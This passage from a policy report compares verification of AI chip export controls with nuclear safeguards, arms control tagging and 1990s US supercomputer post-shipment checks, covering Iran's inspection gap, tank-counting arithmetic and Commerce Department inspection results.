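The IAEA concluded that it also had to look for undeclared material, and that it needed more legal authority for some of the new measures. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their agreements. A country that adopts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including places that hold no nuclear material, such as factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories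 that can find microscopic particles of enriched uranium, sometimes years after the work that produced them. Tips from national intelligence agencies help inspectors decide where to look.

Baker, who also sketches a chip inspection system based on these methods, found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation under the stronger rules, and a successful secret programme would not appear in the record.

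Undeclared chips are harder to find than undeclared uranium. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect uranium particles, but GPUs leave none. The power lines and cooling equipment at a suspect building would also look the same if its chips were lawful.

The other difference makes chips easier to track. A country with its own uranium deposits can mine, process and enrich uranium in secret, without taking any from its declared stock. Every H100, by contrast, comes from a few known factories, so a chip at a secret site must be missing from its recorded location. If a register covered all production from the foundry onwards, inspectors could detect that chips had gone to undeclared sites by checking only the declared ones.

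This reasoning has two exceptions. An American register would never include chips that China designs and makes for itself, or chips that were smuggled before the register began. But old chips become a smaller problem each year as faster ones replace them, whereas a kilogram of undeclared plutonium from the 1970s is still nearly as useful for a bomb as it was then.

### Reports from both ends of a shipment

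A cheaper way to find discrepancies is to ask the sender and the receiver separately and compare their answers. The IAEA does this with exports and imports of nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same method for chemicals that have industrial uses but could also go into weapons. Member states report each year how much of the listed chemicals they exported to and imported from every other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, compares the figures. If one country reports sending 100 tonnes of a chemical and the other reports receiving 60, the OPCW asks both to explain the difference.

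The convention requires both governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer of the most dangerous chemicals on its lists, so the organisation does not have to reconstruct these shipments from yearly totals.

The yearly comparison produces many mismatches, most of them probably innocent. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries report it in different years. Countries differ on whether goods passing through a free port count as imports, and officials may disagree about whether a diluted mixture belongs on the list. Small companies may not know that they have to report. The OPCW ignores differences below a set amount for each chemical, but investigating the rest takes time, and a real diversion could be hard to spot among the innocent mismatches.

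Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs data uses the same method, but without a treaty. The gap between the two countries' figures is too large for December shipping to explain, but the totals cannot show which servers went missing or who sold them. Reports that listed every serial number would remove most of the ambiguity. If Nvidia's customer in Malaysia reported shipping a particular GPU to Singapore and nobody in Singapore reported receiving it, officials would know which chip to ask about and whom to ask.

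Requiring reports from both sender and recipient fails when both tell the same lie. A shell company in Malaysia would truthfully confirm that its GPUs had arrived, then lie about what happened next by claiming to keep them or naming another front company as the buyer. The recipient must also be willing to file a report. Chinese authorities record server imports for customs purposes, but they have little reason to send an American agency a list of serial numbers.

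### Iran and the loss of continuity

Nuclear accounts can develop gaps when inspectors can no longer visit, as happened in Iran. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. By November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

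The IAEA knows fairly well what Iran had before the attacks. It estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten and a half significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* similarly states that the stock would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further.

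Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. The two agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Inspectors had still reached almost all the undamaged sites at least once by February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. In June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said a deal with Iran gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let them in, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

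Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the agency's board in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, when the standard is to check it every month.

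Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for inspections. The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but it could not see what the vehicles carried. If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium they find, and will then have to work out whether any shortfall is under rubble or went somewhere else.

A break of this kind would be easier to repair for chips because inspectors can verify each GPU's identity. If they returned to a data centre after a year, they could check the GPUs there against the old list and confirm that they were the originals. They would still have the same doubts about missing chips, since an owner could claim that they had burned in a fire or been scrapped after failing. A register would therefore need evidence of destruction, such as the return of dead chips to the maker.

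However, a delay in finding missing AI chips would do more harm than a delay in finding missing uranium, because seizing an accelerator after a year and a half cannot undo the training it has done. Finding Iran's uranium now would still prevent almost all the damage.

### Inspection by consent

Iran could shut out the inspectors because they can enter a country only with its government's cooperation. Most governments cooperate, partly because the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology and forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. Most also want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

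Buyers' governments have signed no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to support American chip controls, and China has strong reasons not to help enforce rules meant to hold back its own AI companies. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI if the technology poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Data-centre chips fit the last two conditions fairly well. But Vermeer also emphasises a lasting consensus on norms, and one seems unlikely to form around a rule that restricts one large country for the benefit of another.

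The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only under voluntary offers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for these states covered only selected facilities, and that their agreements allowed them to withdraw material from safeguards. The group includes the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, so a chip treaty that copied this arrangement would apply its weakest checks to them.

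Countries under inspection also worry about who will see what inspectors learn. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A Malaysian or Emirati data centre could raise a similar objection to BIS inspectors and would have a stronger case, because the inspectors would work directly for a foreign government and might see which companies rent the machines.

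An exporter can still obtain consent by making it a condition of sale, much as the treaty does for nuclear supplies. BIS could refuse licences to buyers who do not agree to have their chips counted, and it could stop further shipments if a buyer refused a visit, without proving that any chip had moved. This would put real pressure on a large cloud company that needs new accelerators every year, but little on a shell company that expects to place one order and disappear.

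## Tags for counting weapons in the 1980s and 1990s

Nuclear inspectors begin with a declared stock and look for what is missing from it. Negotiators who wanted to limit missiles and tanks in the 1980s faced the reverse problem, because a country that broke such a treaty would have more weapons than allowed and would leave the extra ones off its declarations.

Treaties that banned a weapon outright were the easiest to check. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so a single sighting of such a missile would show that one side had cheated. A treaty that lets each side keep 500 missiles is much harder to check. An inspector who finds 30 missiles at one base in January and 40 at another in June cannot add the two counts, because some of the missiles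 may have moved from the first base to the second. Inspecting every base at once would prevent double counting, but no government that feared a surprise attack would want to reveal the positions of all its missiles at the same moment.

In 1989, Fetter and Garwin proposed a way to check a treaty limit without counting every weapon, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*. A tag is a hard-to-copy identifier that shows an inspector that an item has been declared. The two sides would make exactly as many tags as the number of weapons the treaty allowed and attach one to each weapon. A limit of 500 missiles then becomes a ban on untagged missiles. A single untagged missile is evidence of a violation, even if the inspector doesn't know where the other 500 are.

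### Twenty thousand tanks

In *Tags*, a later chapter on conventional forces in Europe, Fetter and Garwin calculated how much difference this would make. Suppose a country is allowed 20,000 tanks, with 400 at each of 50 bases, and secretly adds 40 at every base. Inspectors choose bases at random and examine 40 of the 440 tanks at each.

If the tanks have no marks, the inspectors learn very little. They can see that the base has 440 tanks, but the country can say that it moved 40 of them there from somewhere else.

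Painted numbers help slightly. The country gives each extra tank a number copied from a tank at another base, so inspectors have to find the same number twice. If they visit two bases in a week, they examine about 36 permitted tanks and four extra ones at each. Any of the four extra tanks at one base could match any of the 36 permitted tanks at the other, so there are 2 × 4 × 36 = 288 possible pairs. Each pair has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching, so the chance of catching the country is about 1.4% a week, or 50% over a year. Comparing numbers from different weeks would prove little, because a tank could have moved in between.

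If nobody can copy the tags, the extra tanks have none, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Each tank they pick has a 10 in 11 chance of being a permitted one, so the chance that all 40 are permitted is

(10/11)^40 ≈ 0.022

One visit to one base would therefore expose the violation with a probability of about 98%.

The result depends on the country spreading its extra tanks evenly. If it kept all 2,000 at five bases, a random visit would have a 10% chance of reaching one of those bases, and inspectors would need about 22 visits for a 90% chance. The country could also hide the tanks where inspectors aren't allowed. Tags can't reveal a hidden stockpile, but they make one harder to maintain, because the country would risk detection if it used its ordinary depots and training grounds for untagged tanks.

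Fetter and Garwin also doubted that inspectors would often see an untagged weapon. A government about to be caught would do better to delay the visit or refuse it. The usual evidence would then be a suspicious refusal, which is more ambiguous than an untagged weapon.

### What a tag needs, and two designs

A tag must be hard to copy and hard to move to another weapon without leaving a trace. It must also be on an essential part of the weapon. Fetter and Garwin point out that a tag on a tank's fender would be useless, because soldiers could move the fender from one tank to another. The turret would be a better place. If inspectors read tags from a distance, they must also be sure that the reading comes from the tag in front of them and not from a genuine one elsewhere.

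The host country requires that the tag not interfere with the weapon, help an enemy aim at it or collect information that the treaty doesn't call for. Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as necessary, so that the host could take half apart to look for hidden transmitters. They thought a few percent of the weapon's price would be an acceptable cost, and they wanted false alarms to be very rare, since each one could look like an accusation of cheating.

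American laboratories developed about a dozen tag designs. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994) assessed many of them for the Defense Nuclear Agency. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the reflective particle tag. A technician applies clear plastic containing flakes of a shiny iron mineral to the weapon. The flakes set at random angles, so even the maker would struggle to produce a second patch with the same pattern. A camera photographs the patch under light from 20 directions, and a computer compares the pictures with those taken when the tag was new.

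The ultrasonic tag used the missile's own casing, so nothing had to be attached. Casings made of fibre and resin have random irregularities inside, and a scanner recorded the echoes from one spot as a fingerprint. In tests, the scanner very rarely mistook one spot for another, but it too often failed to recognise the right spot, especially when the operator positioned it slightly differently.

The laboratories also tried to defeat each other's tags. In *US START TID Development Program* (2006), Fuller, a former manager of the work, recalls that Livermore, another weapons laboratory, secretly defeated the first reflective particle tag for the military's Joint Staff. Sandia then improved it. After six years and $30 million, a Pentagon-led working group accepted the improved tag and the ultrasonic one. Fuller remembers both as ready for deployment, but Hill and colleagues report that the Defense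 Nuclear Agency never developed the ultrasonic tag into an industrial version.

### The Buddy Tag

Governments were reluctant to let a rival attach anything to a missile. *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, a 1991 Sandia paper by Jordan, sets out the objections. Inspectors would need direct contact with the weapon, and the tag might affect how it worked or help an enemy target it. Inspectors could also recognise a particular missile from one visit to the next, and if they kept finding it at a repair depot, they would learn something about its reliability.

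Sandia's alternative, the Buddy Tag, sits near the missile and records whether anyone has moved the tag. The country receives one tag for each missile it is allowed to keep. When inspectors announce a visit to a base, the host must stop moving missiles and tags there. The inspectors then count both and check that each tag is genuine and has not moved since the announcement. If a base has too few tags, the host cannot bring in more from another base after the visit is announced.

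*A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a country that declares 50 warheads but has 60, divided between two sites. With only 50 tags, at least one site must have fewer tags than warheads. If the country puts the whole shortage at one site, a visit to a randomly chosen site would have an even chance of exposing it.

The motion sensor caused much of the difficulty because it had to detect a slow, careful push but ignore passing traffic. Jordan reports that Sandia's sensor could distinguish an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity from the vibration of a 60,000-pound truck crossing a speed bump four feet away. Sandia apparently never built a complete tag, according to *Princeton’s “Dinky” train helps nuclear arms control researchers* (Princeton University, 2020).

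Sandia and Princeton returned to the idea in the 2010s, this time for individual warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype built from a hobbyist's computer and a motion sensor costing several thousand dollars. It was meant to report any movement of more than a metre and ignore anything under 75 centimetres, but the team called these limits arbitrary. The batteries lasted more than 24 hours, although an inspection might require 48. The team had not yet properly measured the sensor's error rates or asked anyone to try to defeat the finished tag.

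A later Princeton version cost $200 to make. Alexander Glaser and Moritz Kütt tested it beside a commuter railway because two of the railway's cars weigh about as much as a missile launcher. They found that it did not respond to the passing train but still detected a slight push.

Critics of the Buddy Tag repeatedly pointed out that it doesn't check the weapon itself. A country could replace a warhead with a mock-up and hide the real one, and the numbers would still match. Deland and colleagues suggest seals or occasional measurements of the warheads, which would reduce the Buddy Tag's advantage. The same weakness makes the tag a poor fit for chips. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have satisfied an inspector who counted only machines and tags.

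### Why the treaties used plain numbers

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on July 31, 1991, used none of these designs. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* defines a "unique identifier" as a non-repeating production number that the inspected country applies with its own technology. START I required one only on intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers. Under the department's *Notification Protocol*, each side had five days to report a change in the data on these missiles, including the identifier and the location. Inspectors could then compare the numbers they read with those in the reports.

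Fuller does not know for certain why the negotiators dropped the high-technology tags. He considers it plausible that one or both governments found them too complicated or too intrusive, and equally plausible that the tags were dropped because of American politics.

The New START treaty, in force from 2011 to February 2026, kept the plain numbers and extended them to more weapons. The numbers could still be hard to read. In 2013, American and Russian officials were discussing how to repeat a submarine missile's number on its launcher so that inspectors could see it, according to the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013). The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. With so few weapons, each at a reported location,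 a plain number was probably good enough even though someone could copy it.

Tagging conventional forces was a much larger task. The limits NATO wanted on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and helicopters in Europe totalled more than 140,000 items. Fetter and Garwin calculated that even a $15,000 tag on every item would cost about $2 billion, a small sum next to annual military spending. But governments signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990 without tags. According to an August 1991 assessment summarised by Hill and colleagues, tagging equipment in active units was impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. The assessment recommended using serial numbers to follow most weapons to their destruction or conversion.

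A chip's serial number has an advantage over START's identifiers because the manufacturer, rather than the party under inspection, applies it. But it is just as easy to copy, and there are millions of chips to tell apart rather than a few hundred missiles.

### Tags that report a location

Fetter and Garwin also considered active tags, which transmit a signal that satellites can locate. A constant signal would let an enemy target the weapons, so they proposed having each tag transmit once every ten days. If the weapons moved daily, the other side would know the position of only a tenth of them at any time. Alternatively, a tag could record which square of a map it was in and release the record days later. A satellite photograph of a launcher where no tag had been would then be evidence of an undeclared weapon.

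After the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, a new version of the idea appeared for keeping missiles out of a region. A tag on a missile or its launcher would report only whether it was inside or outside a boundary such as the Ural Mountains. An error of tens of kilometres would be acceptable, so the tag could use a commercial satellite service. The two governments could negotiate whether the tag reported continuously, after a delay or only on request. Because satellite navigation signals can be faked, the designers would need a way to detect fakes or another method of location.

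Export controls on chips mostly require similarly coarse information, such as whether a GPU is in China, so a chip wouldn't have to reveal which building it was in. Fear of attack is also a weaker objection for data centres, since large ones are already easy to see from above. Buyers may still worry, as missile owners did, that the device reporting a chip's location could also interfere with the chip.

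### GPUs as their own tags

Tags were proposed for exported computers in 1999 and 2000. A recent Nvidia GPU has a built-in cryptographic key, which is better than an attached tag. Fetter and Garwin had suggested protecting electronic tags with keys in a shielded microchip, and here the microchip is the controlled good. The key adds almost nothing to the cost, and a smuggler cannot easily move it to another machine without moving the GPU. Someone could still relay an inspector's query to a genuine GPU elsewhere, so the inspector would need a direct connection to the machine or a reply too quick to have come from far away.

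Even with a perfect tag, the arms control argument applies only partly to chips. A weapons inspector looks for a surplus, but BIS would look for a shortage at a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The surplus would be in China, where American inspectors are unlikely to see it. At the declared site, the tag's main use is to stop the owner from replacing missing chips with dummies. Baker gives this as the reason for unique identifiers in arms control generally.

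The argument applies more directly to licensed sales to China, because the January 2026 policy sets a numerical limit, capping shipments of each product at half of its US sales. If Nvidia recorded the key of every licensed chip, a chip of the same model later found in China with an unlisted key would be evidence of diversion.

Someone would still have to read that key. Fetter and Garwin proposed putting tag readers in places weapons have to pass through, such as repair depots. For GPUs, Nvidia could check keys when owners ask for warranty repairs or download software. Smugglers' customers could avoid both checks by using independent repairers and copied software, though probably with more breakdowns and delays.

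### Chips sold before tagging began

Fetter and Garwin expected that a country would already have many weapons when a treaty took effect, so inspectors would first have to establish an initial inventory and tag it. Chip regulators would start with a far larger stock. An unregistered A100 found in Beijing might have been smuggled, or it might have arrived lawfully before the October 2022 controls. Inspectors could treat a missing tag as evidence of a violation only after the chip's owner had been required to register it.

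*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for building compliance features into AI chips, suggests a census based on makers' records and any existing government registries. It predicts very high coverage because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centres. This is plausible for the big cloud companies, but much less so for the owners of smuggled chips, who have strong reasons not to report them. Even so, subtracting the registered chips from Nvidia's sales would show roughly how many were unaccounted for and who had first bought them.

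*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by making governments gather their AI chips at declared sites open to inspection. The register would list serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", a sensible allowance for older hardware. Inspectors could add a physical tag, such as a patch of reflective particles, to any chip without a usable key, if the tag could survive years of heat. The draft also counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

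Regulators could also wait until newer chips supply most of the world's installed computing power. If that total doubled every year, chips sold before the register opened would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three, even if none wore out.

If registration of a new model started with the first unit sold, any unregistered unit would be suspect immediately, because there would be no older stock to confuse it with.

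## Checks on exported supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States has tried once before to track powerful computers after selling them abroad. A November 1997 law ordered the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a set speed that American companies shipped to China, Russia, India and 47 other countries. This programme is the closest precedent for tracking AI chips, because the same department now controls those chips out of much the same fear that civilian sales will end up helping foreign armed forces.

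### Security plans for a few large machines

Supercomputers were rare during the Cold War, and American companies made almost all of them. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to other countries (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). Their rules prohibited sales to anyone known to be developing weapons.

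Other buyers could get a machine under licence by agreeing to a set of precautions called a security plan. Sometimes the buyer's government also had to certify the plan. By the late 1990s, American regulations listed 36 conditions that licensing officials could choose from. For example, officials could require the exporter to protect the machine from theft on the way, or an independent consultant to audit the site every quarter. They could also require daily inspection of the usage logs, and make buyers accept visits at short notice or remote electronic monitoring.

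These conditions covered how the buyer used the machine as well as where it was. Someone reading a weather office's log, for example, could notice if half the running time had gone to work other than weather. But in 1998 Commerce officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and monitored no machines remotely. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for compliance.

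### MTOPS and the four tiers

From 1991 the Commerce Department used a single measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed a licence. Manufacturers calculated it from the design of the processors, without running the machine. The Intel 386, a common processor in office computers around 1990, rated about 6 MTOPS. In 1992 the threshold for a licence was 195 MTOPS, equal to about 30 of those processors. The department raised it to 1,500 in 1994.

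In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced this with a four-tier system that grouped countries by the risk that a computer would help a weapons programme.

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone else |
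| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

The checks were weakest in tier 3, where a company selling a machine of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS could ship it without a licence if the company itself judged the customer to be civilian. The company had a commercial reason to reach that judgement and often had little information about the customer. The 1996 change also made violations harder to prove. Exporting without a licence had generally been a violation in itself, but officials now had to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was working for an army or a weapons programme.

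### Computers in Sarov and Changsha

Within two years, American computers had turned up at unauthorised sites, including 16 IBM machines that Russia obtained for Arzamas-16, the closed city where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government asked for the computers back. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that, after two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same city, by then called Sarov.

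In the Chinese case, a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems, an American manufacturer, agreed in December 1996 to supply a computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer went instead to Changsha, in Hunan province, in March 1997. The reseller said that its customer there was an educational institute, while McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as a weapons research facility of the Chinese army. China's trade ministry said instead that the real buyer was a company with military ties and that the paperwork was fictitious. The computer was back in the United States by November 1997.

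Sun could get its machine back because the machine was one large object at a known address. If a smuggler sold 2,000 GPUs to a dozen buyers, American officials would have no single customer to ask for their return.

### What Congress ordered

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) explains that these cases made Congress doubt whether exporters knew enough about their customers. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. President Clinton signed it on November 18, 1997, despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

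The text, in Title 50 of the US Code (War and National Defense), sets out two procedures. Before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, the exporter had to notify the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to the departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. If any of these agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence; otherwise it could ship without one.

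The Commerce Department had to verify every one of these computers, licensed or not, after shipment. Each year, it also had to send Congress a list of the exports, with either the result of each check or a detailed explanation of why it had not made one.

William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that the new rules were "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally". He predicted that the checks would waste scarce staff and that foreign computer makers would gain an advantage.

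### What the notices caught

Exporters filed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead and objected to 101, mostly because they suspected military or weapons-related work. The other nine notices were incomplete. The Commerce Department then approved 16 of the 101 licence applications and denied six. It returned the other 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales.

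Nine of the 101 proposed sales were to customers who had already received such a computer without a licence. GAO took this as evidence that the notices were exposing suspect buyers whom exporters had missed. The Commerce Department replied that nine was only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. Both points are fair, but one would expect a small percentage if most customers were civilian, and the notices were meant to find the exceptions.

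Some exporters avoided the problem by cancelling the application and shipping computers just under 2,000 MTOPS. Nvidia later did something similar with the H20.

The agencies could also object only to customers they knew something about. A Defense Department study of November 1998 noted that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information on it. A new shell company would pass because it has no history. The study also warned that a foreign buyer could appoint an American company to file the notice, and that this company might not know who would use the machine.

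A similar notice for AI chips would still be useful, since it would give BIS a record of each large order before the chips shipped. But BIS should ask more questions when a buyer has no track record, and ten days leaves little time for that.

### What inspectors recorded

The Commerce Department sent out teams, typically of two agents, for two or three weeks at a time, or asked commercial officers at American embassies to make the visit. In fiscal 1998 the teams went twice to Russia and once each to Israel, Egypt and India. Their guidelines told them to find out:

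- the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it
- where it was, with a full address and a contact if the buyer had resold or moved it
- whether the use matched the purpose the buyer had stated
- whether anyone had remote access, and if so who and for what purpose
- whether the site was secure, or suspiciously secure for a commercial building
- whether there were signs of military ownership or of work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons

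Officials checked for upgrades because a buyer could raise a computer's speed after delivery. A machine with room for four processors might leave the United States with one, and the buyer could then add three more, each too slow to need a licence. A finished AI accelerator has no empty slots for extra processors, although its owner can connect it to other accelerators.

Inspectors visiting a computer could confirm its location much more reliably than its use. They had no special training in computers, and experts at American weapons laboratories said that a user could easily hide what a machine was doing. Examining the machine's internal data would have revealed more, but that required a specialist and was expensive and intrusive, as it would be with a GPU cluster today.

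### The first year's results

American companies exported 390 computers covered by the law in its first year, and by the time of the department's report to Congress, officials had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. GAO breaks the figures down by country:

| Country | Exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
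| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

The department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. But the total did not include two computers that a distributor had sold to a military user, apparently in violation of the rules, because the check that uncovered the sale was still open.

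Officials checked the computers they could reach rather than a random sample, which makes the 104 good results weaker evidence against diversion. If ten of the 390 computers had been diverted, a random sample of 104 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, according to the sampling formula used for nuclear inspections. The results are fairly reassuring about Russia and India but provide almost no information about China, which received nearly half of the exports.

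The Commerce Department complained that the visits took agents away from investigations, and that the visits would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. When GAO asked for evidence, the department could not name any other check it had dropped for lack of staff, or estimate when the visits would become impossible. Its prediction was still plausible. American companies sold China 23 computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and they gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998.

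### China's conditions

China had refused American inspections since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty. In June 1998 its trade ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department that allowed some. The memorandum was not legally binding, and China interpreted it narrowly:

- An American request for a visit did not oblige China to agree, and China decided when any visit took place.
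- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American embassy staff could attend only by invitation.
- Nobody could check a computer more than six months after it reached China.

The arrangement also covered only later shipments, so it excluded the 105 computers that had arrived between November 1997 and June 1998. Another 82 arrived after June but lacked a Chinese end-user certificate, a document in which the Chinese government vouches for the buyer. China would not admit inspectors without one, and the Commerce Department had not yet told exporters to obtain it. These two groups make up the 187 computers in China that officials said they could not check. Requests were pending for three more.

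The department closed the second gap in January 1999 by requiring a certificate for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped to China after February 11. The Chinese office that issued the certificates reportedly had a staff of five, so the requirement created a new bottleneck.

Dissatisfied members of Congress proposed the *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999*, which would have banned exports to certain countries until the Commerce Department met its obligations. That October, Congress instead directed the president to seek a more open system of checks with China. The directive had little effect. In January 2002, Commerce official Michael Garcia testified that about 700 checks were outstanding, some on computers too old to still need control, and that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines with possible military uses.

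The United States could have pressed for better terms because China wanted the computers. But exporters kept shipping even when checks weren't done, so China lost nothing by refusing them. The 82 missing certificates show how heavily checks depend on the paperwork completed before a sale. If the Commerce Department had required each buyer to obtain China's consent to a visit before the computer shipped, exporters could not have made the sale without it. For AI chips, BIS could likewise require both the buyer and its government to consent to visits before export.

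### Tags, black boxes and software that expires

Because visits worked so poorly in China, American officials and researchers also considered devices that might do some of the checking. In 1998 the House of Representatives created the Cox Committee to investigate technology transfers to China. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that the committee concluded in its public report of May 1999 that Chinese buyers had evaded the computer controls. The committee recommended that the United States sell China slower computers if China did not accept open checks on their use.

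The committee also described an idea from a 1996 study by RAND, a research organisation, for a tag that would track an exported machine. The tag would find its position by satellite navigation, encrypt it and send it to the United States over a satellite phone network. Early versions already monitored nuclear materials. A more elaborate tag might report what the machine was doing, such as whether a machine tool had been cutting parts that looked like aircraft components.

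RAND said tagging would work only if every seller of the technology used tags, because customers would otherwise buy untagged goods. Buyers would probably have to cooperate too, and RAND said governments should never rely on tags alone.

American developers had also been working since 1994 on safeguards built into the computer. One was an operating system that would run only approved programs. Another was a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would keep a permanent log of what the computer had done. A third, "meltdown" software, would stop the machine unless the manufacturer updated the software at fixed times. Nobody had shown that any one of these was cheap, caught most illegal use and
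could also withstand a determined opponent.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) put tagging and remote monitoring to officials at the Energy Department and three weapons laboratories, and to computer companies. They raised several objections:

- The user of the computer would have to cooperate.
- Legitimate customers abroad might worry about privacy and buy from someone else.
- Watching many computers and sending the data home could take more resources than the government had.
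- Even remote monitoring could not establish what a computer was being used for.
- A user left alone with a tag could tamper with it without the government finding out.

Some of these objections are weaker for AI chips. Recent Nvidia GPUs already contain the key, so a location check needs only a brief exchange of signals with a server, and the cost per chip could be very low. Reporting only the country a chip is in would also ease buyers' worries about privacy.

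The other objections still hold. The owner of a data centre has years of unsupervised access to the hardware, and a smuggler would be the least cooperative user. The best response is probably to investigate any chip that stops reporting, even if nobody can prove where it went. This would work only if most honest owners kept their chips reporting, since otherwise the smuggled chips would be hard to pick out from thousands that had stopped for innocent reasons.

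### How clusters got round the threshold

All of these measures relied on a powerful computer being a single machine that an exporter could describe and an inspector could visit. By the late 1990s this was no longer true, because engineers had learned to build clusters, groups of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a fast network.

In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a cluster called Avalon in four days from 70 commercial processors. It cost $150,000 and had a performance of nearly 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the level at which a civilian buyer in China needed a licence. Each processor contributed only about 540 MTOPS, well below any threshold.

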